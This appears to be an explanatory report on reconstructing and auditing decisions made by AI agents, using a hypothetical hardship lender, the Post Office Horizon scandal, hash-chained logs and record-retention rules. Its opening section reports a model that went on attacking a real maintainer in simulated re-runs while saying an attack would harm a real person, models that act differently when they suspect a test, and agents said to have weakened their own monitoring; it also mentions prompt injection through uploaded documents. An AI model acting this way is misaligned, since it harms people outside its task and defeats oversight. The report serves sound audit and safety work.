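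The edits added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The investigators used nine levels, from no added facts to 16, and ran the model 25 times at each level, for a total of 225 runs. They did the same for nine other models.

With all 16 facts in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89% in the first case and anywhere from about 3% to 31% in the second. These ranges are far apart, so the instruction clearly made a difference in the simulation. This conclusion is fairly firm because the re-run kept all 16 facts and changed only the instruction.

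The investigators also asked the model directly about the maintainer. After about four added facts, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it resumed the task with the same facts, it attacked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison gave answers at odds with their behaviour when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only three clearly did when asked just whether the maintainer was real. The hardship lender shouldn't expect a reliable answer if it asks its agent whether it would have refused Ruth under the correct guide. It has to give the agent that guide and see what it does.

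The starting point of a re-run also affects the result. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions of some kind in nine of its 43 original runs. The re-runs began after the model had settled on its plan, which may be why they ended in an attack much more often. They show what the model tended to do from that point, but not how often it would have reached it.

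The hardship lender could miss the fault if it started the re-run too late. If it re-ran H-31882 from the point where the hardship agent received the understated income, the agent would probably refuse every time, whether or not the guide was correct, because the income figure would already be wrong. The lender has to start before the statement agent searches the guide and run every later step afresh.

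A newer model can be a poor substitute for the original. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of 500 runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of 300. Someone who had lost access to Mythos 5 and tested Mythos 5.1 instead might have concluded that the July incident was almost impossible. If the hardship lender has to use a substitute, it should first give it the original inputs and check how often it makes the recorded decisions, though even then the substitute's results are proxy values.

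Newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main incident analysis because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated. In the 100 scenarios, its reasoning described the tool responses as fabricated in 89% of runs. A hardship agent has less reason to suspect a test, but the lender can reduce the risk by using real stored responses where it has them and making any invented ones look like the real ones.

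The investigators can't establish exactly what would have happened in July. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, and the investigators replaced these with neutral wording in every run. Mythos 5 still attacked, so those words weren't necessary for an attack in the simulation, but the investigators didn't measure how much they had contributed. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was unsound, though they describe their evidence as indirect. Similarly, a lender that rents its model could show that the guide changed the decisions, but not why the model followed the guide so closely.

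### The chance that the fault caused a refusal

Suppose the lender has everything it needs and re-runs Ruth's case 400 times. With the flawed guide, the agent refuses in 130 of 200 runs, or 65%. With the correct guide, it refuses in 20 of 200, or 10%. The share of refusals in excess of what the correct guide would produce is:

(0.65 − 0.10) / 0.65 ≈ 0.85

We can say that there is an 85% chance that the fault caused Ruth's refusal only under certain conditions, which Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). They call this chance the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both happened.

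The difficulty is that nobody can observe the same run with both guides. Imagine that somebody could, so that each of the 200 runs had the same luck twice, once with each guide. Two quite different patterns would fit the lender's results:

| Outcome of the same run with each guide | If the flawed guide never helps a borrower | If it helps as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with both | 20 | 0 |
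| Refused only with the flawed guide | 110 | 130 |
| Refused only with the correct guide | 0 | 20 |
| Granted with both | 70 | 50 |

In both patterns, the flawed guide leads to 130 refusals and the correct one to 20. The fault caused 110 of the 130 refusals (85%) in the left-hand pattern and all 130 in the right-hand pattern. So the figure is exactly 85% only if the flawed guide never turns a refusal into a grant. Otherwise it is higher, and could be as high as 100%. The flawed guide could lead to a grant if, for example, a lower income made the agent treat Ruth as an urgent case and offer a payment holiday.

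The result also depends on how the lender ran the test. The re-runs with the flawed guide have to use the same model, search software and other conditions as the original decision. The two guides should differ only in the sentence about income, because if the lender rewrote the whole document, the comparison would measure the effect of all the changes together. Each run has to start with no memory of earlier runs, or one refusal could influence the next.

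Even if all this holds, 400 runs leave some uncertainty. A standard calculation for the ratio of two rates gives a 95% range of about 76% to 90% for the excess share. With only 20 runs for each guide and the same rates, the range would be roughly 40% to 96%, which is too wide to show that the fault was the more likely explanation. These ranges account for random variation between runs, but not for a changed model or a badly chosen correction.

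The lender can use the stored trace to make the figure more precise or to find that it doesn't apply. The 85% is an average over refusals that may have had different reasons. If the trace showed that the agent had counted Ruth's benefit despite the guide, and had refused her because a bank statement was missing, the lender should compare her case only with re-runs that took the same path. Ruth's 85% also doesn't apply to the other borrowers. If a borrower had no money left even after the benefit, the agent might refuse almost every time with either guide, and the excess share would be close to zero.

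### Paying by probability or by a threshold

Suppose the refusal cost Ruth £1,000 in fees and interest. The lender could pay her £850, in proportion to the 85% chance that the fault caused the refusal. Or it could pay the full £1,000 because the fault more likely than not caused the refusal, which is the test a British civil court would usually apply.

The choice matters more in weaker cases. Suppose that, for another group of borrowers, the agent refuses in 50% of runs with the flawed guide and in 30% with the correct one. The excess share is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50, or 40%. The table compares the two approaches for 1,000 refused borrowers in each group, assuming that the flawed guide never helped anyone and that each wrongful refusal cost £1,000.

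| Excess share | Total loss the fault caused | Total paid under the threshold | Total paid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | £850,000 | £1,000,000 | £850,000 |
| 40% | £400,000 | Nothing | £400,000 |

Under the threshold rule, the lender overpays the first group slightly and pays the second group nothing, though its fault harmed 400 of them. The excess share is above half only when the fault more than doubled the refusal rate, so a firm whose faults always had a smaller effect would never have to pay, however many people it harmed. Paying in proportion gets the total right but gives almost everyone the wrong amount. In the first group, the 850 borrowers whom the fault harmed would each receive £150 too little, and the other 150 would each receive £850 for a loss the fault didn't cause.

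The threshold is also hard to apply. If the flawed guide sometimes helped, the 40% is only a minimum, and the true figure for the second group could be anything up to 100%. The lender can conclude from an excess share above half that the fault probably caused a refusal, but it can't conclude the opposite from a share below half unless it can rule out such help. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. In the car finance scheme, the lender must disprove the loss, and the same rule would be appropriate for the hardship lender because it wrote the guide and controls the evidence.

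A reasonable policy for compensation would be to pay borrowers in full when the fault probably caused the refusal, and in proportion to the probability when it probably didn't but there is a real chance that it did. The lender would pay more than the total loss, but no large group of harmed borrowers would go unpaid. Some remedies can't be divided, such as removing the default from Ruth's credit file. At a probability of 85%, the default should come off.

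Before reducing any payment, the lender should look at why the agent still refused in 20 runs with the correct guide. In a case that calls for judgement, some of those refusals may be fair. But if the policy clearly entitled a borrower to a plan, as it did in H-31882, each refusal would be a second mistake, and the lender should not pay the borrower less because the agent tends to make it.

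## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

In its work on H-31882 and Ruth's case, the lender assumes that every decision left a record and that nobody has changed one since. The British Post Office assumed much the same about its Horizon computer system. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people based on Horizon's figures, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges.

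### Why the Post Office trusted Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in late 1999 to handle counter sales and branch accounts. The system came to process about six million transactions a day, according to the High Court of Justice's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, counted their cash and stock at the end of each accounting period and compared the totals with Horizon's. If the cash was short, they had to pay the difference or ask for time to pay. They couldn't open for the next period without completing the accounts, and they had no way to record in Horizon that they disputed a figure. They could look up individual transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60.

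Horizon kept a detailed record in a separate audit store, which held every event at the counter, including the keys staff pressed. The store was designed so that data could be written only once but read many times. But the Post Office didn't consult it before deciding how to handle a shortfall, relying instead on summaries from other systems, including Credence. Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, held the audit data and charged for requests beyond a yearly allowance, which may have discouraged the Post Office from asking for it.

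The summaries could be wrong. In October 2012, the Credence summary listed the sub-postmaster at Lepton as having reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it, but paid the £76.09 and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he had not reversed the payment. If he had paid without disputing it, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed, and nobody would have checked the audit data.

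In December 2019, in a case that Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters had brought, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. A Fujitsu employee had written in February 2006 that one problem had "been around for years", yet in 2015 the Post Office was still telling the public that it had no evidence of computer faults causing money to go missing.

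The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing, and that an added transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Staff used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Fujitsu had no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 its logs showed only when someone signed in and out. As a result, often nobody could tell whether a strange entry came from the sub-postmaster, a bug or an engineer.

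The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, that volume highlights the human impact of the misuse of computer evidence. The article also describes a bug in the courts' own software that lost or overwrote evidence, and a cover-up that came to light a month later.

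### The legal presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and since 2000 criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If someone does, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked.

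The government asked for evidence on this presumption between January and April 2025. It argued in a press release that the Post Office convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court (UK government). This argument is partly right, since the audit data existed and the Post Office could have asked for it. But the presumption leaves a defendant to find faults in a system the other side controls.

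Reform has been slow. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By March she had replaced this with a milder amendment, which would have removed the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody could reasonably challenge it or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, understood that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and said this left the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). The bill has since become law as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

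Lord Arbuthnot also asked the minister to deal with civil cases (Parallel Parliament), which matter more to the hardship lender because a refused borrower would probably bring one. The government has suggested that the reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely captures. In the lender's file, it would therefore cover the statement agent's income figure of £620 but not the borrower's web form.

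The lender would be unwise to rely on the presumption, because a regulator or an outside reviewer doesn't have to accept it. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. The lender needs different methods to prove that its record is reliable and that it is unaltered, and it is easier to prove that it is unaltered.

### How to detect a changed record

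A good hash function, which computes the short fingerprints described earlier, gives a completely different fingerprint if one character of the data changes. Its designers aim to make it practically impossible to find other data with the same fingerprint.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy rule on four records from H-31882. The rule adds the previous hash to the figure in the record, multiplies the sum by 7, and keeps the last three digits. The first record uses 1 as the previous hash, so its calculation is (1 + 480) × 7 = 3,367 and its hash is 367. For the second record, (367 + 620) × 7 = 6,909, so the hash is 909. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the records form a chain.

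| Record | Figure | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 480 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disability benefit in the bank statements | 480 | 367 | 007 |
| 2. Income reported by the statement agent | 620 | 909 | 389 |
| 3. Essential costs | 940 | 943 | 303 |
| 4. Number of the refusal letter | 5530 | 311 | 831 |

Suppose somebody at the lender wants to hide the missing benefit and changes 480 to 0. If they leave the stored hashes alone, a reviewer who recalculates the first one will get 007, but the file will show 367. A more careful forger would recalculate all four hashes to make the chain consistent. The chain would then end in 831, not the 311 that an outsider had received as the latest hash on the day of the refusal.

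The outsider's copy also shows if records have been deleted from the end. If somebody deletes the fourth record, the other three still form an unbroken chain, but it ends in 943, which doesn't match the outsider's copy.

Checking an early record in a chain of 60,000 decisions means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The lender hashes each record separately, then joins the hashes in pairs, and keeps joining the results until only one hash, the root, is left. With the same toy rule, and 1 as the starting number for every record, the four records give 367, 347, 587 and 717. The lender joins two hashes by adding them, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits. The first pair gives 998, the second gives 128, and joining those gives a root of 882, which the lender sends to the outsider.

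To prove later that the third record is unaltered, the lender shows the reviewer that record and two other hashes, 717 and 998. The reviewer calculates 587 from the record, joins it with 717 to get 128, and joins that with 998 to get 882. With 60,000 records, the proof needs only 16 other hashes. A borrower could check their own record this way without seeing anyone else's.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. From weakest to strongest, they list logs with no protection, logs that allow additions but no deletions, hash chains, and hash chains with digital signatures, which let an outsider check who produced an entry. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed made records tamper-evident. The outside copy is still needed when entries are signed, because anyone who controls the lender's signing key can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

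The outsider should be someone the lender can't instruct to change the copy, such as its external auditor or a commercial time-stamping service. If the lender sends a hash only at midnight, somebody could alter the 10:06 refusal at any time before then without causing a mismatch. Sending one every hour would leave less time for undetected changes and, for 82 decisions a day, would cost little. The lender should also store the name of the hash function, and add hashes from a stronger one if researchers find weaknesses in the first.

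### Finding what the log left out

These checks can't show whether a record was true when it was made. The income of £620 was wrong from the start, and a hash would have shown only that nobody had changed it. A false shortfall that a bug wrote into Horizon would also have passed a hash-chain check. Nor can a hash chain reveal a decision that was never logged. To find these errors and omissions, the lender has to compare the log with something outside it.

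Accountants have had this problem for centuries. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, explained in a passage that the High Court of Justice quoted that accounts need checking against physical reality from time to time, by counting the stock and the cash. Because this used to be expensive, businesses did it rarely, and several mistakes could build up between checks and become hard to separate. Matching two computer records, by contrast, is cheap enough to do every night.

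For the hardship lender, the natural comparison is between grants in the agent's log and new payment plans in the loan ledger, which a different system maintains. An invented month might look like this:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Grants in the agent's log | 1,750 |
| New plans in the loan ledger | 1,752 |
| Matched by decision number | 1,738 |
| In the log only | 12 |
| In the ledger only | 14 |

Matching each decision finds 26 mismatches, although the totals differ by only two, which could be mistaken for a timing difference. The 12 borrowers who appear only in the log may have received a letter granting a reduced payment while the lender went on charging the full one. For the 14 who appear only in the ledger, the agent may have acted without leaving a record, or a member of staff may have set up the plan by hand. The lender should also compare the amounts, since a £90 plan in the log could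 be a £190 plan in the ledger.

Refusals must be checked against another source, because a refused borrower has no new plan in the ledger. Suppose the website and the telephone system together received 2,511 requests that month and the agent's log has 2,500 decisions. Of the 11 requests without a logged decision, eight are still waiting for an answer. The email provider's records show that the other three borrowers received refusals. A fault test that searches only the decision log would miss those three. At that rate, about 72 people would be missing from the log after two years.

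Matching the website's records against the agent's log won't reveal a missing request if the same failure kept it out of both. The two records should therefore come from separate systems, and ideally from separate companies.

The Post Office checked Horizon against other organisations' records, and issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts each year from 2006. Many concerned the National Lottery, whose terminals ran on a different computer system with no automatic link to Horizon. Lottery corrections fell from about £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million by 2011, and then to below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic feed. The judge concluded that the feed had fixed a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless sub-postmasters. When the hardship lender finds a mismatch, it should investigate both records before it asks the borrower for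 money.

### Who should write the log

An agent shouldn't write or control the only record of what it does. The fault that makes it take a wrong action may also make it leave that action out of the record or describe it as a success. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. People with an interest in the outcome, or a well-meaning engineer tidying up after a failure, can also change a log.

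A safer design moves the shared logging code described earlier into a separate program between the agent and its tools, and gives the agent no password for the record store. The engineers who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to delete anything from the store either. A second log should show what each administrator did there, because sign-in times like those Fujitsu kept would not be enough.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) goes further by limiting working agents to proposing changes. A central program checks each proposal against fixed rules, accepts or rejects it, and writes exactly one entry for each decision in a log that allows no deletions. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each agent has access only to its own part of the system, where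 its purchase would appear affordable, but the central program has access to both proposals and can refuse one. It also records the reason, so a reviewer can find actions that were proposed but never carried out.

Sterling proves mathematically that the design enforces its rules and records every decision. The proof doesn't show that the rules are right or that the surrounding software accurately records information from outside. The hardship lender's central program would therefore have logged the refusal of H-31882 correctly without flagging the income of £620. The lender would still need to match the log against the ledger.

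### How far current agent software is from this

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence at three stages: before an agent runs, while it runs, and after its logs have gone missing.

An automatic scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings, of which 269 were critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. If an agent handling borrowers' hardship requests had this weakness, a borrower could hide an instruction in an uploaded bank statement and perhaps get the agent to run it. A reviewer would then have less reason to trust the log. But the scan didn't measure how well the projects keep records. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence band, and a commercial system might do better or worse.

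The evidence from running agents is more encouraging. A program called Aegis sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call, and writes signed, hash-chained records. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was the 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a hardship agent that makes 82 decisions a day, with about six tool calls each, would trigger roughly six false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. However, real attackers will try things that weren't among the 48.

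The third test checked whether an auditor could still tell which agent had done what after the logs were gone. Groups of four to six agents worked together on a text. As each agent wrote, software used a secret key to slightly bias that agent's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor with the keys could then scan the finished text for the patterns. This method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent.

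Its score fell to between 21% and 25% when the researchers removed every agent identifier, against 4% or less for other methods. Nian and colleagues call this result "non-trivial", but guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Unless the score is stricter than the share of correct answers, the result may be little better than chance.

Even at its best, the method would help little with H-31882. The lender would have to install it before the decision, and a figure like £620 is probably too short to carry a pattern. The method can't recover a tool's response, repair an altered record or show whether the agent followed the policy. The researchers also didn't test it against someone trying to erase the pattern. It might help a lender that has only a long report from several agents, but it isn't a good reason to keep fewer logs.

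Nian and colleagues built the tools used in all three tests, and they haven't shown a complete audit working on a single system. They say this would require a working deployment with known violations, a full set of records, and someone to judge the result. A firm can set up a modest version itself.

### Rehearsing a look-back

The trial suggested earlier, with a planted faulty policy document, tests whether somebody can find the fault from the records. The lender can extend it into a rehearsal of the whole look-back, in which staff must also find the affected borrowers and reconstruct the decisions made about them. The rehearsal needs an isolated copy of the agent's system and two groups of staff who don't discuss the exercise with each other. One group plants the fault and keeps a sealed list of the people affected. The other acts as the reviewers and starts with what the lender would probably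 have in a real case, such as one complaint letter.

Suppose the first group puts 2,000 invented requests through the system with a sentence missing from one policy document, which causes the system to get the income of 200 borrowers wrong. The group also deletes ten records and alters five, to test whether the hashes and the ledger matching reveal the changes. The reviewers can use only the stored records. They are not allowed to ask the engineers what the system was doing that week, because in a real look-back those engineers may have left.

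When the reviewers finish, the lender compares their work with the sealed list:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Share of affected people found | 184 of 200, or 92% |
| People wrongly included | 30 |
| Share of affected decisions rebuilt | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Time to find the people | 7 days of one person's work |
| Time to rebuild the decisions | 20 days of one person's work |
| Cost at £500 a day | £13,500 |

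The lender has to define "rebuilt" beforehand, or the reviewers will be tempted to accept a plausible story. A strict definition would require them to give the right outcome, income, policy version and letter, and to point to the stored evidence for each. The lender should also count the people wrongly included, since a team could find all 200 by listing all 2,000.

The 16 people the reviewers missed deserve more attention than the 92%. If 14 of them were missed because no run number linked the hardship agent to the statement agent, the lender has one fault to fix, and can do so before any real borrower depends on that link. If each of the 16 was missed for a different reason, the records are probably unreliable more generally.

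The lender can use these times for planning. Rebuilding 160 decisions in 20 eight-hour days works out to an hour each. At that pace, rebuilding the 6,500 decisions in the real affected group would take one person about four years and cost roughly £406,000, not including the work of calculating payments. If the lender can't afford that, it could add fields to its records that make each case quicker to rebuild.

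A rehearsal can easily make the lender look better prepared than it is, because the people who plant the fault tend to choose one they understand and the records are only days old. The lender should vary the fault each time, for example by hiding it in a saved note or a tool's response, and repeat the exercise after any major change to the agent. It should also have the reviewers try to rebuild 50 real decisions from the oldest month in the archive. There won't be a sealed list to check those against, but the attempt will show whether the reviewers can still open the files.

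## Deciding how long to keep the record

Engineers often set logs to expire within months, but reviews of past decisions reach back much further. For example, the British car finance scheme covers loans signed from April 2007, so the oldest records were almost 19 years old when the FCA made the rules.

The hardship lender can't simply keep everything for 20 years, though. Each file holds a borrower's bank statements and an account of what went wrong in their life. That makes the archive worth stealing, and data protection law limits how long the lender may hold it.

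### How long the law makes firms keep logs

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, as the law firm Shumaker notes in *EU AI Act* (2026). A hardship agent may not count, because it judges whether a borrower can keep paying an existing loan, not whether to lend. But it uses much the same facts as credit scoring, so a lender with EU customers should assume that it counts.

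*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. A hardship agent could arguably comply without storing the policy passages its search returned.

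Two other articles set the period. Article 19, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers, the companies that supply the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* covers deployers, the firms that use it. Providers and deployers must both keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. A lender that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer. If it rents the model, it probably doesn't have to keep logs that only the supplier holds, because the duty covers only logs under its control.

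Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Private firms' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing the model might count as such a change. The regulation also calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 12 and 26. These guidelines could settle how much of an agent's trace counts as a log.

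Under a separate rule, banks and other financial institutions subject to the EU's governance requirements must keep their AI logs with the documents that financial services law already makes them keep, so they must look to that law for the period. For investment firms, the main law is MiFID II. It requires them to keep records of calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. A chat in which an agent takes a client's order would fall under this rule. MiFID II doesn't name the agent's searches and tool calls, but firms must also keep enough records for a regulator to check their conduct, and a trace may be the only evidence of why an agent placed an order. MiFID II doesn't cover consumer loans.

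In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep some records for at least six years and others for at least three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place (Code of Federal Regulations, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, 2012). Brokers must keep their communications for three years, while investment advisers must keep theirs for five, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. The SEC has since allowed brokers to store electronic records in a system that keeps an audit trail of changes, an option that its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement* (2025) describes as catching up with two decades of technology.

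It is unclear whether these rules cover agent traces. *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), treats it as an open question when an agent's activity becomes a record that a firm must keep. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, describes a proposal to exclude the inputs and outputs of AI tools from the communications that firms must keep. If the SEC adopted the proposal, a broker would still have to record a trade but might be allowed to discard the text that led an agent to make it.

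The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has so far offered suggestions about traces. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and working out how to track agents' actions and decisions. It gives no retention period. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* argues that the sentence about prompts isn't a record-keeping requirement. Archive Intel sells archiving software, so it has no obvious interest in playing the duty down. The article also quotes a firmer passage, in which FINRA expects firms to retain chatbot sessions with investors. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), FINRA's report for 2027 puts AI agents under scrutiny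 again.

| Rule | Who keeps records | Minimum period | Does it cover an agent's full trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months, once the rules apply | Unclear; few fields specified |
| AI Act, financial institutions | Those under EU governance rules | Set by financial services law | Automatic logs, with the same doubt about fields |
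| MiFID II | EU investment firms | Five years for client messages, up to seven on request | Messages about orders, yes; internal steps not named |
| Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Three or six years | Unsettled |
| FINRA's 2026 report | US brokers | None for traces | Suggests tracking actions and decisions |

A lender could obey the strictest of these rules and still have no records left from 2007. The shortest required period, six months, would have been too short even for the hardship look-back, which covers only two years. The lender would have logs of about 15,000 of the 60,000 decisions, and could expect to find roughly 1,600 of the 6,500 with the wrong income.

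### The case for deleting

Keeping records for a long time is more dangerous with agents than with older software, because an agent's trace records so much. The hardship lender needed three months of bank statements for only a few minutes, to work out one income figure, but those statements can reveal a borrower's medicines, religious donations, union membership and gambling. Disability benefit payments also point to the borrower's health, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data more strictly than ordinary data.

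Most borrowers in the archive bear the risk of a leak and gain nothing in return. The faulty guide led to a wrong income figure in about one decision in nine, and many faults will affect far fewer decisions.

The longer the lender keeps records, the worse a leak can be. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of copying the whole archive. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A theft would expose about 15,000 decisions if the lender keeps six months of records, and 600,000 if it has kept 20 years of them. Encryption helps, but thieves can keep the files until somebody finds a way to decrypt them.

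Keeping the files carries risks besides theft. An employee might look up a neighbour's file. The lender might use old hardship files to price new loans or train a model, and a company that buys the lender would acquire the files too. A borrower who has recovered from a bad year may reasonably want the lender to delete its record of that year.

The GDPR and Britain's version of it turn these concerns into legal duties. Under data minimisation, a firm may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in identifiable form for only as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask a firm to erase their data, for example when the firm no longer needs it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended AI Act, confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data that firms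 process under the Act.

Two exceptions to the right to erasure matter for look-backs. A firm can refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep, or that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The second exception plainly covers the 6,500 decisions now under review. It is a much weaker justification for keeping every borrower's data for 20 years in case somebody finds an unknown fault, and Britain's data protection regulator tells firms not to keep personal data indefinitely just in case.

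People with a claim usually don't know they have one, so they can't ask the lender to save the evidence. The lender also has a conflict of interest, because deleting a borrower's file protects the borrower's privacy but also destroys the proof of the lender's mistake.

A useful test is what borrowers would accept. Many would probably let the lender keep a short list of income figures for years so that it could pay them if the figures were wrong, but far fewer would want it to keep their grocery purchases. The lender therefore needs to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time.

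### What each way of deleting does to a later search

The lender deletes the long, personal text first and keeps a short core record for longer. For H-31882, the core would include the outcome, the version numbers, the affordable plan, and each income and cost figure, including the £480 that the agent left out. If the core held only the final income of £620, nobody could use it to find the fault. Figures and version numbers take up little space, so the lender should keep plenty of them.

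Deletion also has to work with the hash chain. If the lender removes a bank statement, a reviewer can't recalculate its hash, and an honest deletion looks like tampering. To avoid this, the lender can hash each part of the record separately and keep the hash when it deletes the part. Somebody could still discover a short deleted entry, such as "£480", by hashing every likely amount until one matched. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each part before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the data.

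**Separating identity from content.** The lender replaces the borrower's number in the core record with a random code, and keeps the table that links codes to people in another system. Data protection lawyers call this pseudonymisation. A reviewer can run the fault test on coded records, get a list of 6,500 decisions, and only then ask the keeper of the table for names. The records are still personal data under the GDPR as long as the lender can restore the names. The method suits figures and versions but not bank statements, which often have the borrower's name on every page.

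Destroying the link table would protect privacy far better, but the reviewer would no longer know whom to pay. The reviewer could still count the wrong refusals and might be able to calculate the amount due for each one. A few borrowers might come forward with their old refusal letters, which carry a decision number. The lender could reach the others only through a public notice, and would have no easy way to check their claims.

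The lender can encrypt each borrower's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the records are due for erasure. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups and write-once storage. If the hashes cover the encrypted records, the hash chain stays intact. For a joint loan, the lender should give the record its own key and store a copy of that key encrypted with each borrower's own key, so that erasing one borrower's data doesn't erase the other's evidence. A mistake in the key store or an employee with something to hide could wipe out thousands of records in a second, so the lender should require two people to approve the destruction of any key and should log it.

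A legal hold suspends deletion when a firm learns of a dispute or a possible error. It preserves only the records that still exist when it is placed. Wells Fargo used faulty mortgage formulas for about two years or more before it noticed the problem. If it had kept records for only six months, a hold placed then would have missed most of the decisions made with those formulas. A hold must also cover copies held by suppliers and the records of everyone the error might have affected, not just the person who complained. Software should enforce the hold, because an email from the legal department won't stop an automatic deletion job.

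An independent company can act as custodian of the link table, the keys or the whole archive. This makes it harder for the lender to destroy evidence and protects the records if the lender goes out of business, but thieves could attack the custodian too, and it could also fail. American brokers that store records with another company have a similar arrangement, in which the custodian must promise the SEC access to the records. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, wants to abolish this requirement. According to InvestmentNews, SIFMA calls it a major hurdle to using cloud services and argues that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used the access. Rare use would be no objection for the hardship lender, which would need the custodian mainly in the unusual case where its own records were missing or suspect.

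The table assumes that the lender discovers a fault ten years after the decisions.

| Method | Can it find the affected decisions? | Can it pay the people? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the full text after six years and keep a core record | Yes, if the fault shows in the fields it kept | Yes |
| Code the core record and keep the link table | Yes | Yes, once the keeper releases the names |
| Code the core record and destroy the link table after six years | Yes | Only people who can prove their claim |
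| Destroy each person's key after six years | No | No |
| Delete everything after six months, with a hold on discovery | No | No |
| Leave the link table with a custodian | Yes | Yes, if the custodian still exists |

A borrower may ask the lender to erase their data while the lender still needs the record. The lender should then delete whatever it can't justify keeping, explain why it is keeping the rest, and tell the borrower that it couldn't pay them for a mistake found later if the record no longer identified them. The GDPR also lets borrowers who need their data for a legal claim ask the lender to keep it but stop using it.

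### What storage costs

Storage is cheap enough that it should rarely decide the question. Consider a much larger firm than the hardship lender, whose agents make a million decisions a day with a record of 200 KB for each:

- 1,000,000 × 200 KB = 200 GB a day
- 200 GB × 365 = 73 TB a year
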